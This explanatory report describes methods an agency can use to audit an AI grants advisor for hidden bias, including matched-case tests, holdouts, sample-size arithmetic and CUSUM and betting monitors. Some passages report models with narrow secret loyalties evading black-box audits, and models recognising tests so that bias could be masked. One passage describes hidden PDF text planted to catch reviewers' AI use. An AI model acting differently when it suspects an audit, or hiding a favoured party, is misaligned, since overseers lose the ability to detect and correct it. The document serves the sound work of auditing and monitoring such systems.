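Many applicants now write with chatbots, so the agency might also want to know whether its AI favors applications written that way. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the researchers found that the major models chose their own version 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the original. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own version 91% of the time and the person's 9%. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

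This could mean that a model favours its own writing, or that it favours AI writing in general. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) provides data for separating the two. Five models described products, scientific papers and films, then chose between those descriptions and ones written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, models gave their own writing an extra advantage of only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could have missed one below about three.

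These results suggest that the models share a preference for AI-written text, though some may also favour their own. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own summaries to those of two other models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference for theirs. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The models he analysed date from 2024 or earlier.

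He also shows why an auditor who asks a model to choose between two texts should present them in both orders. In one set of comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B picked whichever description came first 92% of the time. Across the 27 sets with the necessary records, the median share of choices that depended on the order was 40%.

Rewriting a text to change its author also changes its style, however. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between programs without being told who had written them. Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but this was not necessarily favouritism, because Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's code when judging the same programs, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Once the researchers removed differences in style, none of the models showed a significant preference for its own work.

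If the agency has a chatbot polish 1,000 applications without changing their facts, and the AI then recommends more of them than before, the test shows that wording affects the advice. It doesn't show whether the AI is responding to signs of machine writing or to clearer sentences, but applicants who can't afford help with writing are at the same disadvantage either way.

### What a matched-case test can miss

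An auditor has to guess who might benefit from biased advice. The AI vendor is an obvious candidate. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it tested for were also fairly easy to anticipate. But a model could favour a region, a profession or a company that nobody on the audit team has heard of. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits detected almost nothing when the auditors didn't know whom a model favoured, and that knowing helped only somewhat. The agency can test many candidates if it corrects for the false alarms that many comparisons will produce.

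A lean that applies equally to every application leaves no difference to find. If the AI raises everyone's chance of approval from 50% to 53%, it does so in both versions, and the auditor calculates

53 − 53 = 0 points.

The agency could pass every matched-case test and still approve 300 extra grants a year because of the AI. The auditor could more easily find a preference for projects that can start soon, by changing the start date. But a start date may legitimately matter a little, so the agency would have to decide how much influence to allow.

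Altered files may also look artificial, as when a small-town library applies with a chip manufacturer as its partner. A model may behave differently when a file looks like a test than it does in ordinary work. If both versions look like tests, the model may treat them equally, which would hide a real bias. The model's answers can also differ simply because only one version looks like a test.

Finke and Casper found signs that some models treated the cases as possible tests. A keyword search flagged 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic for doubts about whether a story was real, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. In at least 23 answers, Claude models mentioned that they might be undergoing a test. A model that dismisses bad news about its developer as invented test material will appear more loyal than it is. Suspicion could also have made some models more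 careful, and so appear less biased. The newest models from the four companies with a measurable bias were the least biased, which may reflect real improvement or a better ability to recognise tests.

Newer models seem to consider often whether they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from one set of audits. Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably show whether it suspects a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an experiment in which Anthropic made a model mention tests less often, which had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

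A real grant application with one name changed should look less like a test to the model than a situation designed to probe its behaviour. The auditor can make the test harder still to recognise by changing as few words as possible and sending the altered files through the normal system among the day's other applications. The auditor must also keep the altered files out of the archive, where the AI might later retrieve them as precedents.

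Finally, the test measures recommendations, whereas the agency wants to know about decisions. If officers change their decision in only one of every four cases where the recommendation changes, a three-point lean in the advice becomes

0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points

in the decisions. The effect could also be larger than the recommendations suggest, because the summary may present the vendor's partners more favourably even when the AI gives both versions the same recommendation.

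## Having people analyse a share of cases without the AI

To learn what officers would have decided without the AI's advice, the agency has to let people work on some of this year's applications without the AI. A matched-case test can't show this. The agency can run a holdout, have officers and the AI analyse the same applications separately, or keep the AI out of some offices. Holdouts and office comparisons measure the AI's effect on decisions. Separate analysis measures only the gap between the AI's recommendations and people's own judgement, which can be larger or smaller than that effect.

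### Holding out a random share of cases

For a 10% holdout, a computer draws one in ten applications at random, after a clerk has confirmed that they are eligible but before any officer reads them. An officer who receives a held-out application gets the full file and an ordinary search of the archive, with no AI summary, list of options or recommendation. The criteria and the officers stay the same. If officers approve 500 of 1,000 held-out applications and 4,770 of the other 9,000, the agency estimates the steering as

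53 − 50 = 3 points.

Both groups face the same budget, minister and kinds of application. The comparison covers everything the AI does to a file, including which documents it chooses.

The AI should still process the held-out applications and store its recommendations where no officer can see them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. The agency can then check whether decisions match the recommendations more often among officers who see them than among officers who don't. This can reveal the AI's influence even when it causes as many extra approvals as extra refusals.

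### Analysing the same cases twice

In a *blind parallel analysis*, a person analyses a case without seeing the AI's recommendation for it, and the agency then compares the two. The officer reads the file, enters a decision with brief reasons, and locks the entry. Only then does the AI's recommendation appear. For 1,740 applications, the results might be:

| | AI recommends approval | AI recommends refusal |
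|---|---|---|
| Officer would approve | 722 | 148 |
| Officer would refuse | 200 | 670 |

The AI favours approval more often than the officers do, by (200 − 148) / 1,740, or three percentage points.

The effect on decisions depends on what officers do when they see a recommendation they would have disagreed with. If they adopt it half the time, the AI raises approvals by 1.5 points. But officers may find it easier to be talked into a yes than a no. If they adopt 60% of the unexpected approvals and 30% of the unexpected refusals, the effect is

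(0.6 × 200 − 0.3 × 148) / 1,740 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is more than the gap. A slanted summary could also sway officers while the recommendation itself stays neutral, and the parallel analysis would then show no gap at all.

An agency can get both measurements from the same cases if it picks the cases at random and treats the officer's blind decision as final. The blind decisions then serve as a holdout, and comparing them with the AI's stored recommendations shows the gap between the two.

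### Assigning whole offices

An officer who has just read ten AI summaries may apply their standards to a held-out file, and may pass those standards on to colleagues. The agency can limit this by assigning the AI to offices instead of cases. It pairs similar offices and randomly picks one in each pair to use the AI, while the other works without it for the whole trial. The difference in approval rates then includes the effect of habits that officers form by using the AI every day.

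Companies can also have some of their workers handle cases without the AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, only workers in the treatment group had an AI system that handled suitable chats under their supervision. Alibaba gave the system to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so no group was left working without it.

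### How many cases the agency needs

Suppose the agency wants to find a shift from 50% to 53%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With equal groups, the number of cases in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so

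n ≈ 7.85 × 0.50 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The agency therefore needs about 8,720 applications in total, most of a year's work. The earlier figure of 1,660 cases assumed that the agency already knew its baseline and accepted a much larger chance of missing the lean.

Few agencies would give up the AI for half their cases. With h held-out cases and a cases decided with the AI, the requirement becomes

1/h + 1/a = 0.03² / (7.85 × 0.25).

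In a 10% holdout, a is nine times h, which gives about 2,420 held-out cases out of 24,200. The last column of the table shows the *detectable shift* after one year, which is the smallest change in a decision rate that a given test would usually find.

| Share held out | Held-out cases needed | All cases needed | Years at the agency | Detectable shift after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,360 | 8,720 | 0.9 | 2.8 points |
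| 25% | 2,910 | 11,630 | 1.2 | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 2,420 | 24,200 | 2.4 | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 2,300 | 45,900 | 4.6 | 6.4 points |

Reserving a smaller share of cases does little to reduce the number officers must decide without the AI. Even with unlimited AI-assisted cases for comparison, they would still have to decide about 2,180 applications unassisted. A smaller share mostly makes the agency wait longer for a result. The supplier may replace the model several times during that wait, and the result would then be an average over different versions.

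Blind parallel analysis needs fewer cases because both answers concern the same file. If officers and the AI disagree on a share d of files,

n ≈ 7.85 × d / 0.03²,

which is about 1,740 when d is 20%. If they disagreed on 32.5%, the rate assumed earlier for two officers, the agency would need about 2,830.

Comparing offices is the most demanding design, because offices differ for reasons of their own. Suppose each office handles 500 applications a year, and their underlying approval rates vary with a standard deviation of three points. The number of offices needed on each side is

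7.85 × 2 × (0.25/500 + 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 25.

The agency would need 50 such offices but has only 20. Even with unlimited applications per office, it would need 16 offices on each side, or 32 in total. Subtracting each office's average for the three years before the AI would reduce the number needed, but if the differences between offices never changed, the agency would still need 12 on each side, or 24 in total.

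### Why the officer has to answer first

The parallel analysis is only worth doing if officers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Suppose an officer reads the recommendation first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. The 348 disagreements in the example fall to 174, and the gap falls from three points to 1.5. The agency would conclude that the AI usually reaches the same answers as its staff. A more persuasive AI would lower both figures further and make the agency more confident in that conclusion.

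In the Swiss trial reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026), officers assigned refugees to one of the country's 26 cantons. For about half of the cases, an algorithm recommended the canton where it predicted the best job prospects. For the rest, the software picked a canton at random from those with room under the quotas. Officers followed the recommendation on their screen 97% of the time, without knowing how it had been chosen. This may have been reasonable, because Switzerland already distributed such refugees by quota and the officers had little information that would have favoured another canton. But their agreement was not independent confirmation of the recommendations.

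Once the officer's answer is locked, she can look at the AI's and change her mind. The AI may have found a letter she overlooked, and the applicant shouldn't be worse off because of the experiment. The agency should keep both her answers. The share she changes gives a rough estimate of the recommendation's influence, but it is probably too low, since people may defend a view they have already written down. It also can't show what she would have decided if she had started from the AI's summary.

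### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

The bail trial in Dane County, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), randomised cases by case number. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the risk scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors didn't know the next number, so they couldn't time a charge to get the printout or avoid it. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the arrested person's job and family.

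The assignment period ran for about 30 months. The first year provided 1,891 usable cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations influenced the judge, although the overall bail rate barely changed. With this many cases and a bail rate of about 25%, the smallest detectable shift in that rate was roughly 5.6 percentage points.

The printout may also have had opposite effects on the judge's decisions about women and men. The judge demanded cash bail from 20.9% of women without the printout and 16.2% with it. For men, the rate rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. Gender wasn't an input to the score. Imai and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and with only 400 women in the data, the drop could easily be chance. To detect such differences reliably, an agency would need the full sample size for each group it compared.

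The same court handled cases with and without the score, so earlier printouts may have affected later decisions made without one. Imai and colleagues tested for this effect and found no evidence of it, but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, they acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect it. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a second randomised trial of the same instrument, in Utah.

### AI in peer review

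*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of AI use in peer review from public records, before anyone had randomised it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. The researchers ran a commercial AI detector on all 28,028 reviews from 2024. They subtracted the share it had wrongly flagged in reviews written before ChatGPT, and concluded that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews.

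They then took papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each to a paper on a similar topic with the same number of reviews, all human. The two papers also had to have the same scores on all but one review. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. One would expect the same pattern at the grants agency if the AI mainly changed decisions in close cases.

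But the reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who did may already have been busier, less expert or more generous, and matching papers doesn't remove differences between reviewers. Later observational studies also broadly associate AI use with more favourable reviews, but not uniformly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which AI-associated reviews were more lenient toward weaker papers. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) links AI use to both higher and lower scores, though more often to higher ones.

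*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that ICLR ran in autumn 2024, during the review process for its 2025 conference. An LLM system read finished reviews and suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The researchers randomly divided 11,553 papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. Of the 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

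The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant and conclude that the feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. But with roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the 1.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a rise of three points. The AI had no access to the reviewers' scores and gave no opinion on acceptance, so any rise would have been a side effect of better-written reviews.

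### Trials in public administration

The Swiss refugee trial, a careful recent experiment with government decisions, covered 2,000 cases placed between January 2020 and June 2023. Refugees in the control group spent 22.3% of their first three years in work, and those in the algorithm's group spent 2.2 percentage points more. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points. Since officers saw a recommendation in both groups, the trial compared two kinds of advice and couldn't show how they would have decided without any.

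Bansak and colleagues also gave each group its own quotas, so that the groups never competed for the same places. At a grants agency, the groups would compete for money. Suppose the agency can afford 5,000 grants for 10,000 applicants and uses the AI for half of them. If officers approve 2,650 applicants in that half, only 2,350 grants remain for the other half, where officers would otherwise have approved 2,500. The approval rates are then 53% and 47%, a difference of 6 percentage points, when the AI really raised approvals by only 3.

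Separate budgets prevent this, but if officers always spend the whole budget, both groups will have about the same approval rate whatever the AI does. The agency then has to look at who gets the grants instead of how many there are. Similarly, the algorithm in Switzerland could change which refugees each canton received but not how many.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a child protection trial in Northampton County. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, the trial randomised whether supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records. Showing supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. An overall placement rate would have obscured the difference between these groups, which is another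 reason to compare cases with similar hidden recommendations.

Both trials used systems that predict a number from structured records. Experiments with language models in government have mostly measured whether staff get more answers right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for caseworkers, who have to know the rules of complicated benefit programmes. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average. But eligibility questions have right answers, and accuracy on them would not fall if the chatbot pushed caseworkers towards one outcome in cases that could reasonably go either way.

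A planned trial in Sri Lanka comes closer to policy decisions. The trial, registered in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026), will test whether a generative AI platform improves officials' use of evidence in policymaking and is due to run until January 2028.

### Officers who use AI anyway

A holdout fails if officers paste the held-out files into a chatbot. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports on a trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference, which randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, while the other allowed reviewers to use them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging papers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive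 policy admitted to at least one forbidden use.

Suppose the grants officers secretly use AI on 22.5% of held-out applications, and it sways them as much as usual. The measured steering is then

(1 − 0.225) × 3 ≈ 2.3 points.

If the agency knows the share, it can divide by 0.775 to recover the three points. Bansak and colleagues made a similar correction for cases where the assignment didn't change the canton, which raised their estimate from 2.2 to 2.5 points. But the correction also magnifies random error, so the agency needs about 1.7 times as many cases. It also assumes the chatbot that officers use secretly has the same lean as the official system, and that they use it on typical files, not just the hardest ones.

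ICML also tried to catch reviewers who broke the ban on AI use. The LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty* explains that the organisers hid text in the papers' PDF files that a person wouldn't see but a model would read. They detected AI use by 506 reviewers subject to the ban, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. ICML's programme chairs report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that they rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers who broke the rules.

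The agency could hide similar text in held-out files, but this wouldn't catch an officer who describes the case to a chatbot in her own words. Blocking chatbots on office computers wouldn't stop her from using her phone. Anonymous surveys are probably the best way to estimate how much chatbot use remains, but staff may answer less honestly if the agency has just punished their colleagues. Giving officers enough time for the held-out files would remove one of the main temptations to use a chatbot.

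### Habits and skills that outlast the AI

Officers who follow the rules can still contaminate the holdout if they have picked up the AI's preferences. Wang and Baiocchi give exact definitions for changes of this kind, which concern the outcomes of decisions. Applied to approval rates, with invented figures, they look like this:

| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Long use of the AI (53%) against never having used it (50%) | 3 points |
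| Immediate | First use of the AI (52%) against never having used it (50%) | 2 points |
| Habituation | Long use (53%) against first use (52%) | 1 point |
| Skilling | AI withdrawn after long use (51%) against never having used it (50%) | 1 point |

The global effect is the immediate effect plus habituation. A holdout among experienced users measures the global effect minus the skilling effect, or two points.

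Randomising case by case can also understate how much an AI improves decisions. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and constant use makes officers 10 points more likely to agree with it. In a long trial that shows the AI's advice in a random half of cases, officers develop only half of this habit, so they agree five points less often than they would in normal use. Each extra agreement with the AI has an 80% chance of being right, compared with 20% for the opposite answer. The trial therefore understates the share of correct decisions by

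5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes from repeated use. They propose randomising people instead of cases, so that some people always have the AI, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Researchers could then estimate the AI's immediate effect from the people who start late, and its skilling effect (how past use has changed people's own skill) from those who stop.

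In simulations with the habit just described, the design was more accurate overall than randomising cases only when there were more than about 833 decision-makers. With a habit twice as strong, it needed about 175. The agency has 50 officers, so it would probably do better with an ordinary holdout, even a somewhat biased one. It could add a few officers who have never used the system. Their decisions would give a cleaner baseline as long as they stayed apart from their colleagues, but they would be too few to estimate an approval rate precisely. Wang and Baiocchi's calculations assume an algorithm that stays the same and gives one recommendation, whereas language models write long answers and change with use.

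Loss of skill is a separate problem that may push the estimate in the opposite direction. After two years of relying on summaries, an officer might miss the letter on page 47 that proves the library has matching funds, and refuse its application. If such mistakes lowered approvals in the holdout to 48%, the agency would measure five points of steering, but part of that would come from officers' real dependence on the AI rather than from a lean in its advice.

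Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on such deskilling as nascent. The agency can check for it by giving officers old files with known facts and counting what they miss, ideally starting before it introduces the AI. Regular unassisted work should help officers keep their skills, so it makes sense to rotate the held-out files among all of them. But with a 10% holdout, each officer would then handle only about 20 unassisted files a year.

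### Hard cases that leave the holdout

A manager under pressure may send difficult held-out applications back to the AI, leaving only the easier ones in the holdout. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out applications are difficult, and officers alone would approve 20 of these and 480 of the other 900. The full holdout would have an approval rate of 50%, but without the difficult applications the rate is 53.3%. The agency compares this with 53% in the AI group and finds no steering.

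The Swiss trial prevented this kind of selection at the start. The software drew a case's group only after officers had confirmed that the case was eligible, so nobody could choose cases to suit the assignment. The grants agency should do the same and log every transfer.

It should also count each application in the group to which the computer assigned it, even if an officer later used the AI. Statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. If officers approve 23 of the 100 difficult applications with the AI's help, the holdout's approval rate is

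(480 + 23) / 1,000 = 50.3%,

and the measured steering is 2.7 points. The estimate is slightly diluted but no longer distorted by the choice of cases. If managers sent back half the holdout, though, most of the effect would disappear from the comparison.

### Cost and fairness to applicants

A design that uses fewer cases can take more staff time. Suppose an officer handles 200 applications a year with the AI and 150 without it. A holdout of 2,420 cases then adds only about four years of one officer's time, because someone has to decide those applications anyway. A blind parallel analysis of 1,740 cases adds almost 12 years, nearly three times as much, unless the agency lets the blind decisions stand instead of also processing every file in the usual way.

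An agency could save work by testing only the close cases, where a lean affects decisions most. In the simplified agency, a three-point lean overall is a 4.6-point lean among close cases, which reduces the number of cases needed in each half from 4,360 to about 1,840. But someone has to identify the close cases before the experiment. If the AI did this, its lean could influence which applications entered the test, while having officers do it would use up some of the time saved.

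Applicants may object that chance decides how the agency treats them. In a 10% holdout, 1,000 people a year have a 50% chance of a grant instead of 53%, so about 30 fewer of them get one. People in the holdout may also wait longer, but the agency can send all its decisions on the same day. It can also give both groups the same right of appeal. The agency should compare the decisions made before any appeal, because an appeals officer who used the AI would make the two groups' results more alike.

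The grants agency could also ask applicants for permission. ICML let authors insist on the stricter policy, and they did so for 29.4% of papers. If the agency randomised only among applicants who accepted either procedure, the result might not hold for the others. The Swiss trial didn't ask refugees for consent. A university ethics board waived the requirement because the experiment was part of routine placement and used administrative records.

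Randomising is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the AI improves decisions. The 30 missing grants might have gone to poor projects, in which case the held-out group received the better procedure. Once the results clearly favour one procedure, the agency can hardly justify using the other on some applicants just to keep its baseline.

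## Monitoring the whole stream of recommendations statistically

A holdout shows what officers decided without the AI during one period. The agency can later use that result to estimate how many new applications officers would approve without the AI, and compare this number with how many the AI recommends approving. Statistical monitoring repeats the comparison with every new recommendation and raises an alarm when the difference becomes too large to be chance.

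Without a baseline, monitoring can still detect a change, such as a rise in recommended approvals from 50% to 53% in the week of a software update. It can also detect inconsistency, for example if the AI recommends 58% of library projects in one office and 48% of very similar ones in another. But neither finding shows which figure is closer to what officers would have decided without the AI.

### Preparing the record

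The agency first codes each recommendation by direction and beneficiary. For the library's application, the direction is approval, and the beneficiaries include the library, its region, adult education and any company the project would pay. Approvals and refusals are easy to code. A summary that only hints at a conclusion is harder, and coders will make mistakes. If they reverse 10% of the codes at random, a three-point lean shrinks to

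(1 − 2 × 0.10) × 3 = 2.4 points,

and the agency needs about 1.6 times as many cases to find it. Two people should code a sample separately to show how often they disagree.

The agency also has to decide in advance what would count as a problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false predictions of reoffending differed by race. The developer answered that a given score meant the same risk in each group. Both claims are correct on the same data because they use different definitions of fairness.

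Next, the agency adjusts for case mix by using the held-out decisions to estimate how likely an officer without the AI would be to approve each kind of application. A well-documented request for a small sum might have an 80% chance of approval, and an ambitious plan from a new organisation 20%. These estimates have to come from unassisted decisions, because AI-assisted ones would already reflect any lean the AI had introduced. They should also use only facts from the application. If the agency adjusted for a merit score that the AI had written into its summary, an overly generous recommendation would look normal whenever the score was overly generous too.

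### Keeping a running total of the evidence

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is a running total of the evidence for a lean. Each recommendation adds a score to the total or subtracts one, and the total never falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score).

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for the scores. It counts deaths, which the agency can replace with recommended approvals. If p is the expected probability of approval for a case, the scores are

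approval: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

refusal: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)].

R is the size of the lean the agency wants to find, expressed as an odds ratio. An approval rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 53% means odds of 0.53/0.47, so R is 1.128. With this R, an approval in a case with an expected probability of 50% adds 0.058 and a refusal subtracts 0.062, as in the earlier calculation for a single decision.

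Six applications might produce this run:

| Application | Expected probability of approval | AI's recommendation | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Approve | +0.058 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 80% | Refuse | −0.097 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | Approve | +0.095 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 50% | Refuse | −0.062 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 80% | Approve | +0.023 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 20% | Approve | +0.095 | 0.151 |

Approving the third application adds four times as much to the total as approving the fifth, because officers would have approved most applications like the fifth anyway. After the second application, the total would have been −0.039, so the agency resets it to zero. Without these resets, years of ordinary recommendations would build up a large negative total, and a lean that began later would have to cancel it before triggering an alarm.

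The *sequential probability ratio test* adds up the same scores but never resets the total. The agency concludes that there is a lean if the total reaches an upper limit, and that there is none if it reaches a lower one. This test suits a question the agency wants to settle once, whereas a CUSUM suits monitoring with no planned end.

The alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. The following figures are approximate averages for applications with an expected probability near 50%:

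| Threshold | Recommendations before a false alarm, if there is no lean | Recommendations before an alarm, if the AI leans by three points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,700 (about a year) | 1,200 (six weeks) |
| 4 | 30,000 (three years) | 1,700 (two months) |
| 5 | 85,000 (more than eight years) | 2,300 (three months) |

With a threshold of 5, the agency would usually detect a new three-point lean within a few months. But the chart is tuned to leans of that size, so a one-point lean would take around 14,000 recommendations, or well over a year, to raise an alarm.

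This chart detects only a lean toward approval, so the agency needs a second one to detect a lean toward refusal. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, ran charts in both directions on the health scores that newborns receive five minutes after birth. They calculated the expected rates of low scores from births in 2001 to 2004 and used them to monitor births in 2005. They designed the charts to detect a 50% rise or a 50% fall in the odds of a low score, both much larger changes than the 13% rise in odds at the grants agency.

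### What expected deaths revealed about Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) in northern England, murdered patients, mostly older women, for more than two decades. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. One was an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest. Shipman visited her at home in January 1986, and her relatives then found her dead on the sofa. Nobody would have been surprised if a doctor had certified such a death as natural. The inquiry concluded 16 years later that Shipman had killed her.

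The total number of deaths was much harder to explain than any one death. In 2001, Richard Baker, a professor working for England's chief medical officer, counted the certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or at his practice. He compared them with the number expected based on other local GPs. By 1998, Shipman had signed certificates for 175 more women and 49 more men aged 65 or over than expected. In 2002, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group, mostly by examining the deaths one by one.

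A sequential test could have raised an alarm long before Shipman's arrest in 1998 if someone had collected the figures at the time. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied one to data on his patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. It gave an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come 13 years before the arrest, but after 64 of the 260 confirmed and probable murders.

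A team at Imperial College London later tested whether health authorities could monitor GPs routinely, using death records from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 GPs. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs, even after the team adjusted for patients' ages, and the records contained little else about how ill the patients had been. The team therefore allowed for differences between GPs' patients that it couldn't measure, and for the false alarms that come from monitoring so many doctors at once. Twelve GPs crossed the threshold, including Shipman. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures.

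A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, an English public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, estimates that this chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It adds that the alarm alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. Someone still had to investigate all 12 cases and find that only his had no innocent explanation.

The Shipman calculations worked because the expected number of deaths came from other local doctors, who weren't killing their patients. If they had been doing so at the same rate, his figures would have looked ordinary. If one AI prepares the files in all 20 of the grants agency's offices, comparing the offices wouldn't reveal a lean they all share. The agency needs the held-out decisions as its baseline.

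### Checking after every case

An agency that monitors its AI will want to check the results often, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk only if the agency checks once. If it checks after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as a result is significant, the risk rises to about 19%, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes nearly certain.

Statisticians have developed *anytime-valid* tests, which allow the data to be checked any number of times. One kind measures the evidence by how much money an imaginary gambler has. Suppose she starts with $1 and stakes 6% of her money, at even odds, on each recommendation being an approval. An approval multiplies her money by 1.06 and a refusal multiplies it by 0.94. If half of all recommendations are approvals, the game is fair, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however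 long she plays. The agency can therefore check her money after every case and raise an alarm at $20. If the AI recommends approval 53% of the time, she reaches $20 after about 1,660 cases on average.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test for differences in how a system treats two groups. The gambler adjusts her stake based on earlier results, so she doesn't need to know the size of the difference in advance.

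On credit, census and insurance data, they compared betting with a conventional test that an auditor repeats after every batch. The conventional test was usually slower than betting when corrected for repetition, and although it was occasionally faster uncorrected, it then raised far too many false alarms. Their method also works when the auditor samples some regions more heavily than others, if the auditor knows the sampling odds, so the grants agency could send more large applications to its holdout without biasing the test.

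An agency may not care about very small leans. Chugg and colleagues show how to set a tolerance, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) combines a tolerance with explicit stopping rules for auditors who can only send a system cases and observe the answers. A tolerance makes detection slower. If the agency tolerates a one-point lean and the actual lean is three points, only two points are left to detect, which takes about (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many cases as with no tolerance.

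A single gambler is slow to detect a lean that starts late. After a year of 10,000 ordinary recommendations, her dollar would typically have shrunk to about a hundred-millionth of its value. If the AI then began to lean by three points, she would need roughly another year just to get her dollar back. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting a new gambler with each case and adding up all the gamblers' money. A CUSUM is similar but counts only the most successful gambler's money.

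Zhou and colleagues' method also lets the gambler work out what has changed, whereas an ordinary CUSUM requires the agency to choose in advance what to count. A language model reads the items so far and proposes yes-or-no questions that might distinguish recent items from earlier ones. The gambler then bets on the answers for the next item. Because she bets before seeing that item, she can change her mind as often as she likes without invalidating the test.

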